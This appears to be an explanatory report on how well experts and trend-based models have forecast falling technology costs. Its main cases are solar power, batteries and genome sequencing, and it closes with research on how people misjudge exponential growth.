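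Way and colleagues acknowledge that the modellers intended these projections as scenarios, not forecasts. The 2,905 projections also came from only nine teams, so they are far from independent. But policy assumptions can't explain why every one of them showed costs falling so slowly. Even when Way and colleagues plotted only the projections with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation, the projected costs of solar electricity were consistently much higher than the historical trend implied.

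Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers had added limits on how fast solar could grow and floors below which its cost could not fall. They did this because an integrated assessment model typically looks for the cheapest path, and under Wright's law, building more solar makes it cheaper, which makes it worth building still more. Without limits, the model may build solar faster than any real industry could. But the modellers had little evidence about where to set the limits, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the published floors.

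Way and colleagues also point to a forecast, published in 2010, of solar costs in 2020. It used Wright's law without error bars and was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the International Energy Agency or the integrated assessment modellers. One successful forecast is easy to pick out afterwards, but nobody could have adjusted this one to fit the outcome.

Specialists in renewable energy made similar errors. In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, researcher Ryan Wiser revisits a study from ten years earlier. He and his colleagues had expected large American solar projects to cost roughly $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050, but by 2022 such projects cost $1,000 per kilowatt.

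### A trend line with error bars

A bare trend line gives no indication of how large an error to expect. Farmer and Lafond add one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a constant average amount plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the annual rate of change from the Moore's law model), and n_t is the shock, with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast starts from the higher price and falls at the usual rate, rather than returning to the old trend line.

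To forecast τ years ahead, the method takes the latest logarithm of cost, y_t, and adds τ times its average past yearly change. With m past changes, that average, the estimated drift, is (y_t − y_{t−m})/m. It depends only on the first and last costs because the values in between cancel out.

The variance of the forecast error, leaving aside a correction for small samples, is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

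The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the drift. A small error in the estimated annual rate adds to the forecast error every year. The second term overtakes the first after five years if the drift is estimated from five past changes, and after 33 years if it is estimated from 33.

Actual costs tend to move in runs, with one unusually good year followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, and they denote the strength of this effect by θ. If s stands for τ + τ²/m, the variance becomes

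$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)s - 2\theta\right]$$

Their worked example is solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They use a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15, a θ of 0.63 and 33 past changes. For 2030, τ is 17, and the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.

For the range, s is about 25.8 and the expression in square brackets is about 66.2. The variance is then 0.0225 × 66.2/1.397, or about 1.07, which gives a standard deviation of 1.03. On a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing the cost by e^1.03, or 2.8. The same calculation gives the following forecasts in 2013 dollars:

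| Year | Median forecast ($ per watt) | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.86 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.62 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.42 |

The 2013 price is about 1.65 standard deviations above the median forecast for 2030, so the chance of a 2030 price at least that high is about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond report.

Woodwell Climate (2026), a white paper on the future of power prices, puts the fall in solar prices over the past decade at 14% a year, using data from the International Renewable Energy Agency. If modules had followed that path from 2013, they would have cost about $0.18 per watt in 2023. That is well below the median forecast of $0.30 but inside the two-in-three range. The trend would have been too slow, but the range was wide enough that this price should not have surprised anyone using the method.

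Expert forecasts are sometimes similar to this model's. Using the figures above, the model gives about a 75% chance that modules will cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030. Farmer and Lafond found broadly comparable probabilities in a 2008 elicitation by Curtright and colleagues. But in a 2012 elicitation by Bosetti and colleagues on the cost of solar electricity, individual experts gave ranges that looked narrow compared with the model's.

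### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran a backtest, a test on past data that uses only what was known at each date. At each date, they used the latest six years of a technology's costs to forecast its cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and polyester fibre.

The errors grew with the forecast distance at about the rate the formula predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward too much or too little progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

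So the backtest doesn't support a general rule that trend lines underpredict progress. If anything, long-range trend lines overpredicted it. The energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied had an unusually good decade, and a forecaster who now adjusts every trend line to predict faster progress would be treating that decade as normal.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the actual ones, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. Estimating θ directly from the cost records gave about 0.25. Setting θ to zero, which means no carry-over, would reduce the chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 from 5% to about 1%. Still, a single value of θ gives roughly the right errors for all forecast distances up to 20 years, which is a real success.

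Which trend formula forecasters use seems to matter less than whether they use one. When Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on past data, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

### Did the tests include only successes?

A selection effect distorts the backtest, because Farmer and Lafond chose technologies partly by how their costs turned out. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this on each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

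Suppose a technology's cost falls for ten years and then rises for ten. A trend line drawn in the tenth year would badly underestimate later costs, but the test probably excludes the technology because its cost shows no overall improvement. The finding of no significant bias therefore applies to technologies that kept improving. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how likely a technology is to keep improving.

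The exclusions were especially heavy in energy, where they removed six of the ten technologies in the original data: nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, gas-fired power stations, gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. Of the 53 technologies that remained, about three-quarters were chemicals and only four were in energy.

Most technologies have no falling cost trend to extend. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

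This objection is weaker for solar than for a young technology. By 2010, solar modules had been getting cheaper for three decades, so forecasters could identify solar as an improving technology without hindsight. With only five or six years of data, it is much harder to tell a lasting trend from early progress that will soon stall.

### Floors, materials and deployment

Even a long trend can end. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz in 2021 that there could be floors that prices "smash into on their way down". Solar prices had just risen slightly after years of decline, because polysilicon, the main raw material for most panels, had become much more expensive.

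Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for cost floors and leave them out of their forecasts. Costs have fallen below the floors assumed in older models, which is a reason to doubt any particular floor, but materials still cost something and their prices don't reliably fall. In Way and colleagues' own data, electricity from coal and gas became much cheaper for part of the twentieth century as power stations improved. Fuel then made up a growing share of the cost, and fuel prices have shown no clear trend for 140 years. Solar panels use no fuel, but if silicon, silver and glass came to make up most of their cost, they could stop getting cheaper in a similar way.

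A temporary shortage is a smaller problem, because the random-walk method treats it as a shock. Solar module costs moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which is one reason the forecast range for 2030 is so wide.

Wright's law also needs a production forecast. When Way and colleagues tested their version on past solar, wind and battery costs, most outcomes fell within its 95% ranges. But they gave the model the capacity that the world later installed, which nobody knew when the forecasts would have been made.

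In the International Energy Agency's 2010 solar scenario, total capacity doubled about 1.8 times between 2015 and 2025. With a 20% cost decline per doubling, the cost would have fallen by 33%. Actual capacity doubled about 3.4 times, which implies a fall of 53%. Even the right cost formula would therefore have given a much too pessimistic forecast if it had used the scenario's capacity figures.

Extrapolating trends over long periods can produce the opposite error. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, an article about electric trucks, finds that battery prices have fallen by 28% per doubling of cumulative production, while production has grown by 60% a year. It combines the two trends to forecast $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, compared with about $100 in 2024. But if production grew by 60% a year until 2050, it would double more than 17 times and the price would fall to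 about 30 cents, which is absurd for a product that contains several kilograms of processed material. The price would reach $27 after only four doublings, or about six years of such growth. The forecast must therefore depend on a judgement about when growth slows, which matters far more than the precise learning rate.

Learning rates are uncertain too. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a survey of 13 studies in which the cost of solar falls by 10% to 47% each time production doubles, depending partly on the period and region. For a tenfold increase in production, the lowest rate gives a 30% fall in cost and the highest gives 88%. An analyst can change the forecast a lot by choosing the period, so a trend line is less objective than it looks unless the analyst fixed the rule for drawing it in advance.

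Analysts must also decide which production to count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Their costs may depend on worldwide production, or mainly on production in one region or of one design. These assumptions can lead to very different forecasts even when the learning rate is the same. Electrolysers lack the decades of data that help narrow such choices for solar.

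### Have the experts caught up?

Recent cost projections are closer to the trend but still too high for solar and batteries. *Are we too pessimistic?*, a 2025 review by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared actual costs with more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies published since 2020. Large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt on average at the end of 2023, less than almost all the studies had projected for that year. The average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630, so some studies projected a higher cost for 2050 than the actual cost in 2023.

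Part of that spread is reasonable. Labour, permits and finance cost more in some countries than in others, so a national projection above the world average isn't necessarily a mistake. Onshore wind also looks different from solar, because its projected costs for 2030, about $940 to $1,660 per kilowatt, are well within the $770 to $2,100 range for current projects.

Battery forecasts were too cautious. The article on electric trucks cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, which pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

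Wind experts have also remained cautious about the rate of progress. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a repeat survey in which experts forecast those declines by 2050, and attributes the outlook partly to cost reductions over the previous five years. The forecast works out to about 1.5–2.2% a year over three decades, whereas Way and colleagues put the historical rate for wind near 10%. It is too early to score this forecast, but it resembles the solar forecasts in which experts accepted the latest level and expected much slower progress from then on.

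Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* that models based on past data did better than expert elicitations in the initial comparisons, and call for tests on more data. Outside replication would be especially useful because the same researchers appear in so many of these studies. Rupert Way worked on the 2021 comparison, the 2022 energy article and this review, and Farmer is an author of the 2022 article and both of the earlier backtests.

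### Why experts are too cautious, and what might help

Gambhir gave Quartz a social explanation. Experts who predict that something will become 80% cheaper in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", even though this has already happened with solar. The cost of solar systems did fall 15% a year in the 2010s, which compounds to 80% over a decade.

The remark is an insider's impression, and no one has tested it against the forecasts. It fits public forecasts better than elicitations, where an expert answers an interviewer's questions and doesn't have to persuade colleagues. It also doesn't explain why Gambhir and colleagues found that forecasters had expected nuclear power to become cheaper than it did. Offshore wind forecasts erred the other way, with Quartz reporting that costs fell faster than any of the 2014 forecasts Gambhir examined had predicted.

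Trancik and colleagues discuss a broader idea, which they call the pessimism hypothesis. The hypothesis is that experts dwell on the barriers they know about, overlook possible improvements, or misjudge how small gains accumulate, even though one might expect them to oversell the technologies they work on. They treat this as a matter for research, not an established bias. As one remedy, they suggest showing experts how cost has varied with time and production before asking for estimates.

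Another proposal is to combine, over several rounds, the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Wider ranges would reduce overconfidence but would not correct a central estimate that is too high.

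Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for estimating its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project needs customising. Researchers then use the record of earlier technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. When the team tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. All three had become cheaper, so the test did not show whether the method would have predicted the rise in nuclear power's costs.

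## Did experts underestimate the fall in genome sequencing costs?

Dated predictions mostly contradict the popular claim that the fall in genome sequencing costs took experts by surprise. Sequencing has become cheaper far faster than solar power, but experts predicted a sudden drop and roughly when it would happen, and their ten-year target was about right. The predictions that clearly failed were too optimistic. However, few dated predictions survive, and most come from one American agency or from companies that sold sequencing machines.

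### What the cost series measures

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. From 2001 to 2022, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tracked what sequencing cost at the large centres it funded. Its figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and machines, with the cost of the machines spread over three years. They leave out technology development, quality control and nearly all analysis, such as finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's.

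NHGRI estimated the "cost per genome" by multiplying the sequencing centres' reported cost per million bases, whatever species they were sequencing, by the amount of raw data a human genome would need. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, show how far the estimate can be from the cost of a real project. The estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is about the same size as the human genome and came out that year, cost about $30 million, partly because the work had begun when prices were higher.

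The type of sequencing being priced has also changed. Since January 2008, the estimates have assumed that a centre can align its DNA fragments to an existing human reference sequence. This is easier than assembling a genome from scratch, so Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe the $1,000 genome as "really the $1000 alignment".

Popular accounts of the fall in sequencing costs often start from the $3 billion budget of the Human Genome Project, which produced the reference sequence. That budget also paid for genetic maps, work on other species and new technology. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

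### A sudden drop, then a slow decline

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reproduce the series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. It divides into periods with very different rates of decline:

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
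| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
| April 2015 – October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% a year |

Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which copies a piece of DNA so that the copies stop at different points, then sorts them by length to read the bases. The machines that replaced it read huge numbers of short fragments at the same time. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of a million bases fell from $397 to $3.81. The cost per genome fell less, by 95%, because short fragments are harder to place, so centres have to read each base about 30 times on average, compared with six times for Sanger sequencing.

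NHGRI's series makes the drop in cost look more sudden than it was, because it only began to include the new machines in January 2008. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) reports that 454 Life Sciences sequenced James Watson's genome in 2007 for about $1 million. NHGRI's figure for that year was still $7–9 million.

The smaller drop in 2015 came from an Illumina system that used largely the same chemistry but ran many machines in parallel.

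NHGRI's chart compares the cost of sequencing a genome with a Moore's law line that halves about every two years. The cost ends far below the line, but only because it fell faster than the line before late 2011. From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost fell by a factor of 15, while the line fell by a factor of 38.

The series ends in 2022, so no price for 2025 or 2026 is strictly comparable with these figures. If the 12% annual decline has continued, the same accounting would give about $290 per genome at the end of 2026. Manufacturers advertise lower prices, and MGI's *Sequencing and the Human Genome Project* gives under $100 per genome for customers who sequence up to 50,000 a year. But MGI dates the $100 genome to 2020, when NHGRI's centres were spending between $512 and $702, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what laboratories spend.

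### The Human Genome Project

The earliest forecasters were too optimistic. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that scientists in 1985 expected a human genome project to cost about $100 million. Within three years the estimate had risen to $3 billion.

The official plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), by NIH and the US Department of Energy (DOE), kept that figure of $200 million a year for about 15 years. The budget implied a forecast that sequencing costs would fall at least tenfold. At the 1990 cost of about $10 per base, sequencing 3 billion bases would have cost $30 billion. The planners postponed the full sequence until better methods made it affordable.

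The cost fell about a hundredfold. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Goals* compares a target of 25 cents per finished base with an actual cost of under 9 cents in November 2002. The project's planners therefore underestimated the fall, but by much less than experts did for solar. In 1998, with only about 6% of the sequence complete, they moved the finishing date forward by two years, to 2003, although linear extrapolation from their progress would have suggested postponing it.

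The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, two and a half years ahead of schedule and 10% under budget. NHGRI (2003) recalled that many scientists had been "deeply skeptical" in 1990. Many probably were, but this is the sponsor's recollection, made while announcing the project's success. Without dated forecasts from the sceptics, nobody can check how accurate they were.

### Where the $1,000 figure came from

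The $1,000 genome began as a slogan. David Schwartz of the University of Wisconsin told Bio-IT World that he proposed it at an NHGRI retreat in 2001. After he said the institute needed technology that could sequence a genome in a day, someone asked what that should cost, and he "thought for a moment" and said $1,000. NHGRI officials say they had already coined the term. Both accounts are memories from nine years later, and neither includes a calculation or a date for reaching that price.

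By 2002, some predictions were too optimistic. *A cheap personal genome?* (Pray, 2002) describes an October 2002 panel where speakers talked of sequencing a genome in an afternoon, minutes or even seconds. At a Boston symposium that year, the founder of U.S. Genomics presented a method that would soon sequence a genome in an hour. The company abandoned its sequencing programme a year later.

NHGRI was more careful. Its July 2002 workshop, summarised in NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002), concluded that costs could fall 100-fold in five years if engineers integrated existing technologies, but that a $1,000 genome would need a further 100-fold to 1,000-fold improvement and "many new ideas".

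In October 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) announced over $38 million in grants to reduce the cost of sequencing. It expected the nearer-term projects to make a $100,000 genome possible within five years (NHGRI, 2004). The NIH call for proposals set a goal of cutting costs 10,000-fold, to $1,000 per genome, in about ten years. The National Academies' *The Genomic Revolution* (2006) also described a $1,000 genome within ten years as a goal.

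By around 2010, companies were promising a $1,000 genome much sooner. Discover's *Genomics has bad news for the singularity* quotes a report that the Californian manufacturer Pacific Biosciences expected that in three years it could sequence a genome for under $1,000.

| Made | Prediction | Kind | Due | Cost in NHGRI's series when due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 100-fold fall in five years | Judgement of what was possible | July 2007 | $8.9 million, about a 7-fold fall |
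| October 2004 | $100,000 within five years | Expectation for funded projects | October 2009 | $70,333 |
| 2004 | 10,000-fold fall in about ten years | Target | 2014 | $4,008–5,731 |
| 2006 | Under $1,000 within ten years | Target | 2016 | $1,176–1,508 |
| About 2010 | Under $1,000 in three years | Company's forecast | 2013 | $5,096–6,618 |

At the 2002 workshop's deadline, the cost was still about 14 times the workshop's figure, but the 100-fold fall was complete by October 2008, only 15 months late. When a cost drops suddenly, a small mistake about timing produces a large mistake about the cost on a given date.

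The $100,000 forecast was the most accurate, yet it would have looked far too optimistic for most of its five years. If the cost of a genome had fallen at a steady exponential rate from its October 2004 level to $100,000 in October 2009, it would have been about $800,000 in October 2007, but it was nine times that.

The institute was still confident in August 2007, when NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster and Cheaper Tools for DNA Sequencing* described several new machines, some already on sale, as having "great potential" to reach $100,000. The industry already expected a change of method two years earlier, when Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) reported the view that the big Sanger machines were near the end of their technological life.

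The $1,000 target is harder to score. The cost was still four to six times the target in 2014, came close in late 2015 and first fell below $1,000 in February 2019. But the call was literally for a 10,000-fold cut from $10–50 million, which would be $1,000–5,000, and by that measure the centres were roughly on time. In a later call, written when a genome cost $5–10 million, NHGRI still put the goal about ten years away, so the target date had moved back a little.

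NHGRI was also funding the technology it predicted, which makes its accuracy less impressive as forecasting. But the machines that came to dominate the market used technology from Solexa, a British company that was not among the grant recipients in October 2004.

Experts seem to have underestimated how far the cost would fall in the first few years after the break. NHGRI's targets were $100,000 in 2009 and $1,000 in 2014. A constant percentage decline between them would have put the cost at about $16,000 in October 2011, but the actual cost was half that. Three years later, however, the actual cost was almost six times the $1,000 target.

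### After the break

Predictions made during the rapid fall tended to assume that it would continue. In *"Learning Curves" and Genomics*, Carlson (June 2008) thought new technologies might speed up existing rates and did not expect them to slow. This was right for about three years. Physics Today (2010) wrote that the faster-than-Moore's-law growth of sequencing showed "no signs of abating", but it slowed in late 2011.

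Some of the optimism came from differences in which costs people counted. In 2010 Complete Genomics, a sequencing company, said that it routinely spent less than $1,000 per genome on chemicals, while NHGRI's figure was about $30,000. David Dooling, of Washington University's genome centre, estimated that an advertised $10,000 genome cost about $30,000 after including staff, computing, equipment and overheads. Clive Brown, of the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore, told Bio-IT World that most manufacturers could already claim a $1,000 genome if they counted only chemicals, and by that measure the predictions of 2010 had already been met when they were made.

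The Archon Genomics X Prize would have settled the question with audited costs. It offered $10 million for sequencing 100 genomes in 30 days at $1,000 each, to a high standard of accuracy. Its founders cancelled it in August 2013 because they felt it had been "Outpaced by Innovation", according to *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome from 2001*. NHGRI's centres were then spending about $5,500 per genome.

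### Experts against trend lines

Trend lines would have predicted genome sequencing costs much less accurately than the experts did, the opposite of the result for energy costs. In October 2004, extending the trend from the first three years of NHGRI's series would have put the $1,000 genome in 2023. Extending the longer record, in which the cost per finished base fell by about 32% a year from 1990 to 2002, would have put it around 2030. The institute's forecast of "about ten years" was more accurate than either.

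Even with error bars, a trend forecast would have missed the size of the fall in sequencing costs between October 2007 and October 2008. Suppose a forecaster in October 2007 had applied Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method to the six yearly changes since 2001. The logarithm of cost had fallen by an average of 0.43 a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The median forecast for October 2008 would have been $4.6 million, with a 95% range of roughly $3.2 million to $6.8 million. The actual cost was $342,502, more than 13 standard deviations below the median.

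The method failed because it estimates the likely size of future shocks from past ones, and all the past shocks came from gradual improvements to Sanger sequencing. Costs from that period couldn't be used to predict how much sequencing would cost on a different kind of machine, or when that machine would go on sale. Solar module costs have also moved away from their trend, but never by anything like 95% in a year, so their past variation was a reasonable guide to their future variation.

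New equipment doesn't always break a trend. In the years before 2002, laboratories replaced flat slabs of gel with thin tubes called capillaries, but the NHGRI workshop found that costs had still followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 1990. Capillaries improved Sanger sequencing, whereas the machines of 2007 replaced that method.

Extrapolating from the years after the break would have been just as bad. If the average decline from 2007 to 2011 had continued for another four years, a genome would have cost about $8 in October 2015. It actually cost $1,245, about 150 times as much.

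Engineers who had seen prototypes had information that could not be found in the cost record. This is a good reason to trust specialists over a trend line when a new method is close to market. But this is one event, and the experts could easily have been wrong. If the new machines had failed, as U.S. Genomics' did, the trend line would have seemed the better forecast and NHGRI's target would have been another example of hype.

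### Cheap sequencing and slow medicine

Medical care has changed much more slowly than the price of sequencing, even though the $1,000 genome was supposed to make sequencing a routine part of it. This is largely because producing the data is only the first step.

As early as 2010, the cancer researcher John McPherson warned that a $1,000 genome could come with "a $20,000 analysis price tag". If he was right, cutting the cost of sequencing from $1,000 to $100 would reduce the total by only 4%. Other specialists disagreed about which cost would matter. Chad Nusbaum, of the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre, worried about data storage. Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, thought computing costs were trivial but expected interpretation to occupy researchers for 50 years.

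A sequence is useful to a doctor only if someone knows what its variations do, and interpreting them is slow. Researchers have found strong statistical links between more than 70,000 genetic variants and human traits or diseases, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that most of the known connections between genes and health are still poorly understood. More sequencing helps find such links, but explaining one can take years of laboratory work, which has not become thousands of times cheaper.

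Clinical sequencing is also more demanding than the sequencing tracked in NHGRI's series. Cancer specialists may read a patient's DNA more than 90 times over, rather than the 30 times assumed in the cost estimates, and they compare the tumour with healthy tissue. For other purposes, doctors don't need a whole genome. Sequencing only the parts that code for proteins has consistently cost between a seventh and a third as much, and a chip that tests for nearly two million known variants costs about $50.

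The 2002 workshop expected the use of sequencing in medicine to lag behind the fall in price. It envisaged wide use in healthcare in 20 to 30 years, or between 2022 and 2032. MGI, which sells sequencing machines and so has reason to be optimistic, still describes routine sequencing for everyone as "within reach".

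## Do people, and experts, misjudge exponential growth?

Most people underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition, and in early 2020 specialists in infectious disease did too. This exponential growth bias is a plausible but imperfect explanation for the low solar projections. Someone who ignores compounding would still expect annual solar additions to keep rising in a straight line, but the official projections had them staying nearly level.

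### The 1975 experiment

Most work on the bias starts from an experiment that the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. In a scenario about pollution, they showed people five exponentially growing numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. If these are yearly figures, they multiply by about 2.7 each year and reach about 22,000 five years after the last one. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth, which in this example would be below 2,200.

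Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed" and urges researchers, who cite it increasingly often, to read it critically first. Five numbers don't determine how a series continues, which is a weakness of any such task. A fourth-degree polynomial also passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, but it reaches only about 4,350 when the exponential reaches 22,000. A participant who followed that curve perfectly would seem to have underestimated growth by a factor of five. Participants might also have reasonably doubted that pollution could rise nearly 150-fold in five years.

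The psychologist Gregory Jones argued that people extrapolate by fitting polynomials. If so, they should give higher answers when they see more points from the same curve, because more points call for a polynomial of higher degree. The simplest curve through only the first, third and fifth numbers is a quadratic that reaches about 950, while the simplest polynomial through all five reaches 4,350. But *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that extra points did not improve people's answers. In a reply to Jones, Keren favoured the view that people recognise the growth as exponential but get its rate wrong. Jones did not concede, and the two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict low answers.

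Later experiments remove the ambiguity by stating the growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told 116 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, that a country had 974 infections and that the number was growing by 26% a day. The correct figure after 30 days is almost a million. The median answer was 15,000, not far above the 8,600 that straight-line growth would give.

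Schonger and Sele asked for intuitive answers without a calculator. Few people can work out 1.26³⁰ in their heads, so large errors are unsurprising. But most of the errors were too low, and difficulty alone should produce errors on both sides of the right answer.

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the economists Levy and Tasoff gave people an easier task. They asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the values of two financial assets and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use calculators or get help from others. An estimated 96% still underestimated compound growth to some degree, so the bias is real, whatever the faults of the 1975 study.

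### Three models of the error

If a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by c each period, its true value after t periods is x₀cᵗ. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, people perceive

$$\hat{x}(t) = \alpha\, x_0\, c^{\beta t}$$

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a correction that people make by picking a larger number regardless of the growth rate. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers in the 1975 study and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. (They apply the correction α once per period, where later authors apply it once overall.)

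Stango and Zinman brought the idea into economics in 2009. The simple form of their model omits the correction, so β alone measures the bias. They found in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that people who made larger errors on an interest-rate question had more short-term debt relative to income and saved less.

Levy and Tasoff object that the 1975 model has people underestimating growth even after one period, before anything has compounded. Three-quarters of their participants got that case exactly right. In their own model, a person perceives part of the interest as compounding and the rest as piling up without earning anything further. At a constant growth rate i, one dollar appears to become

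$$p = (1 + ai)^T + (1-a)\,iT$$

after T periods, where a measures accuracy. A person with a = 1 is correct. A person with a = 0 perceives 1 + iT, which is a straight line. Levy and Tasoff estimate that about a third of Americans are at zero and that the median is 0.6.

The models differ a good deal for a quantity that grows by 40% per period for ten periods:

| How a person perceives the growth | Multiple after ten periods |
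|---|---|
| Correctly | 28.9 |
| Levy and Tasoff's median (a = 0.6) | 10.2 |
| Half the exponent (β = 0.5, no correction) | 5.4 |
| A straight line (a = 0) | 5.0 |
| 10% per period, whatever the true rate | 2.6 |

The person who perceives half the exponent in effect mistakes 40% growth for 18% growth. The last row comes from Timmers and Wagenaar, who describe an α of 1.1 and a β of zero as not unusual for people looking at rising curves. Such people expect some growth, but how much they expect doesn't depend on how steep the curve is.

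These formulas describe people's answers, but not necessarily how people think. Some low answers have nothing to do with compounding. When Levy and Tasoff asked about an account with regular deposits, a third of the answers were smaller than the sum of the deposits.

### What makes the error larger or smaller

Giving people the doubling time instead of the growth rate greatly reduces the error. Schonger and Sele told a second group of 111 people that infections doubled every three days, which is equivalent to growth of 26% a day. Their median answer was 256,000, compared with 15,000 in the first group. The first group perceived about 39% of the exponent (β), and the second about 80%. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and anyone who remembers that ten doublings multiply a number by roughly a thousand can get close to the correct answer of about a million without a calculator.

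With slower growth, the bias in the doubling-time group disappeared. When infections doubled every eight days (9% growth a day), the true figure after 30 days was about 13,000. The median estimate was 15,000 among people given the doubling time and 5,000 among those given the rate.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000, which is nearly all of the infections. Participants' answers were far too low, and lower than their own estimates of growth at the two rates implied. Comparing two policies raises a similar question, so people may misjudge a policy's effect even more than they misjudge growth.

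People also predict better when the series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave Dutch students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. About a quarter of the students now predicted correctly, and β for the median student rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. A falling series leaves less room for error because the numbers shown already cover most of the fall, and the series can't go below zero.

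Many rising quantities can also be expressed as falling ones. If the solar industry installs 10 GW a year and grows by 40% annually, installing one gigawatt takes 876 hours in the first year, then 626, 447, 319 and 228 hours over the next four years. After ten years of growth, it takes 30 hours. This is the same forecast as 289 GW a year, but it seems more believable.

The benefit was smaller for graphs. In a second experiment, 27 students saw pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, and judged which would reach the edge of the chart first. One curve in each pair started slowly and grew steeper, while the other changed fastest at the start and then flattened. Both would reach the edge at the same time. The students chose the flattening curve in 67% of cases, and whether it was rising or falling made almost no difference. The effect was largest for the steepest curves.

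Logarithmic charts should help more, because they turn exponential growth into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, varying the scale and the amount of noise. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as real data on technologies always are.

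Logarithmic charts may lead general readers to make a different mistake. In *Is my visualization better than yours*, people who saw a logarithmic scale were better at judging which curve would grow faster, a question that about 40% of those who saw a linear scale got wrong. But they misread the small tick marks as if the scale were linear, and they tended to overestimate growth, while the linear group underestimated it. Levy and Tasoff's graphical aid had no effect on exponential growth bias.

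General education doesn't seem to protect people either, since Levy and Tasoff found no relationship between the bias and schooling or age. Numeracy may matter more. In an April 2020 British survey, the median layperson predicted 250,000 COVID-19 infections by the end of the year, while the median prediction among the most numerate quarter was 800,000. Both were far below the true figure of about 6.4 million.

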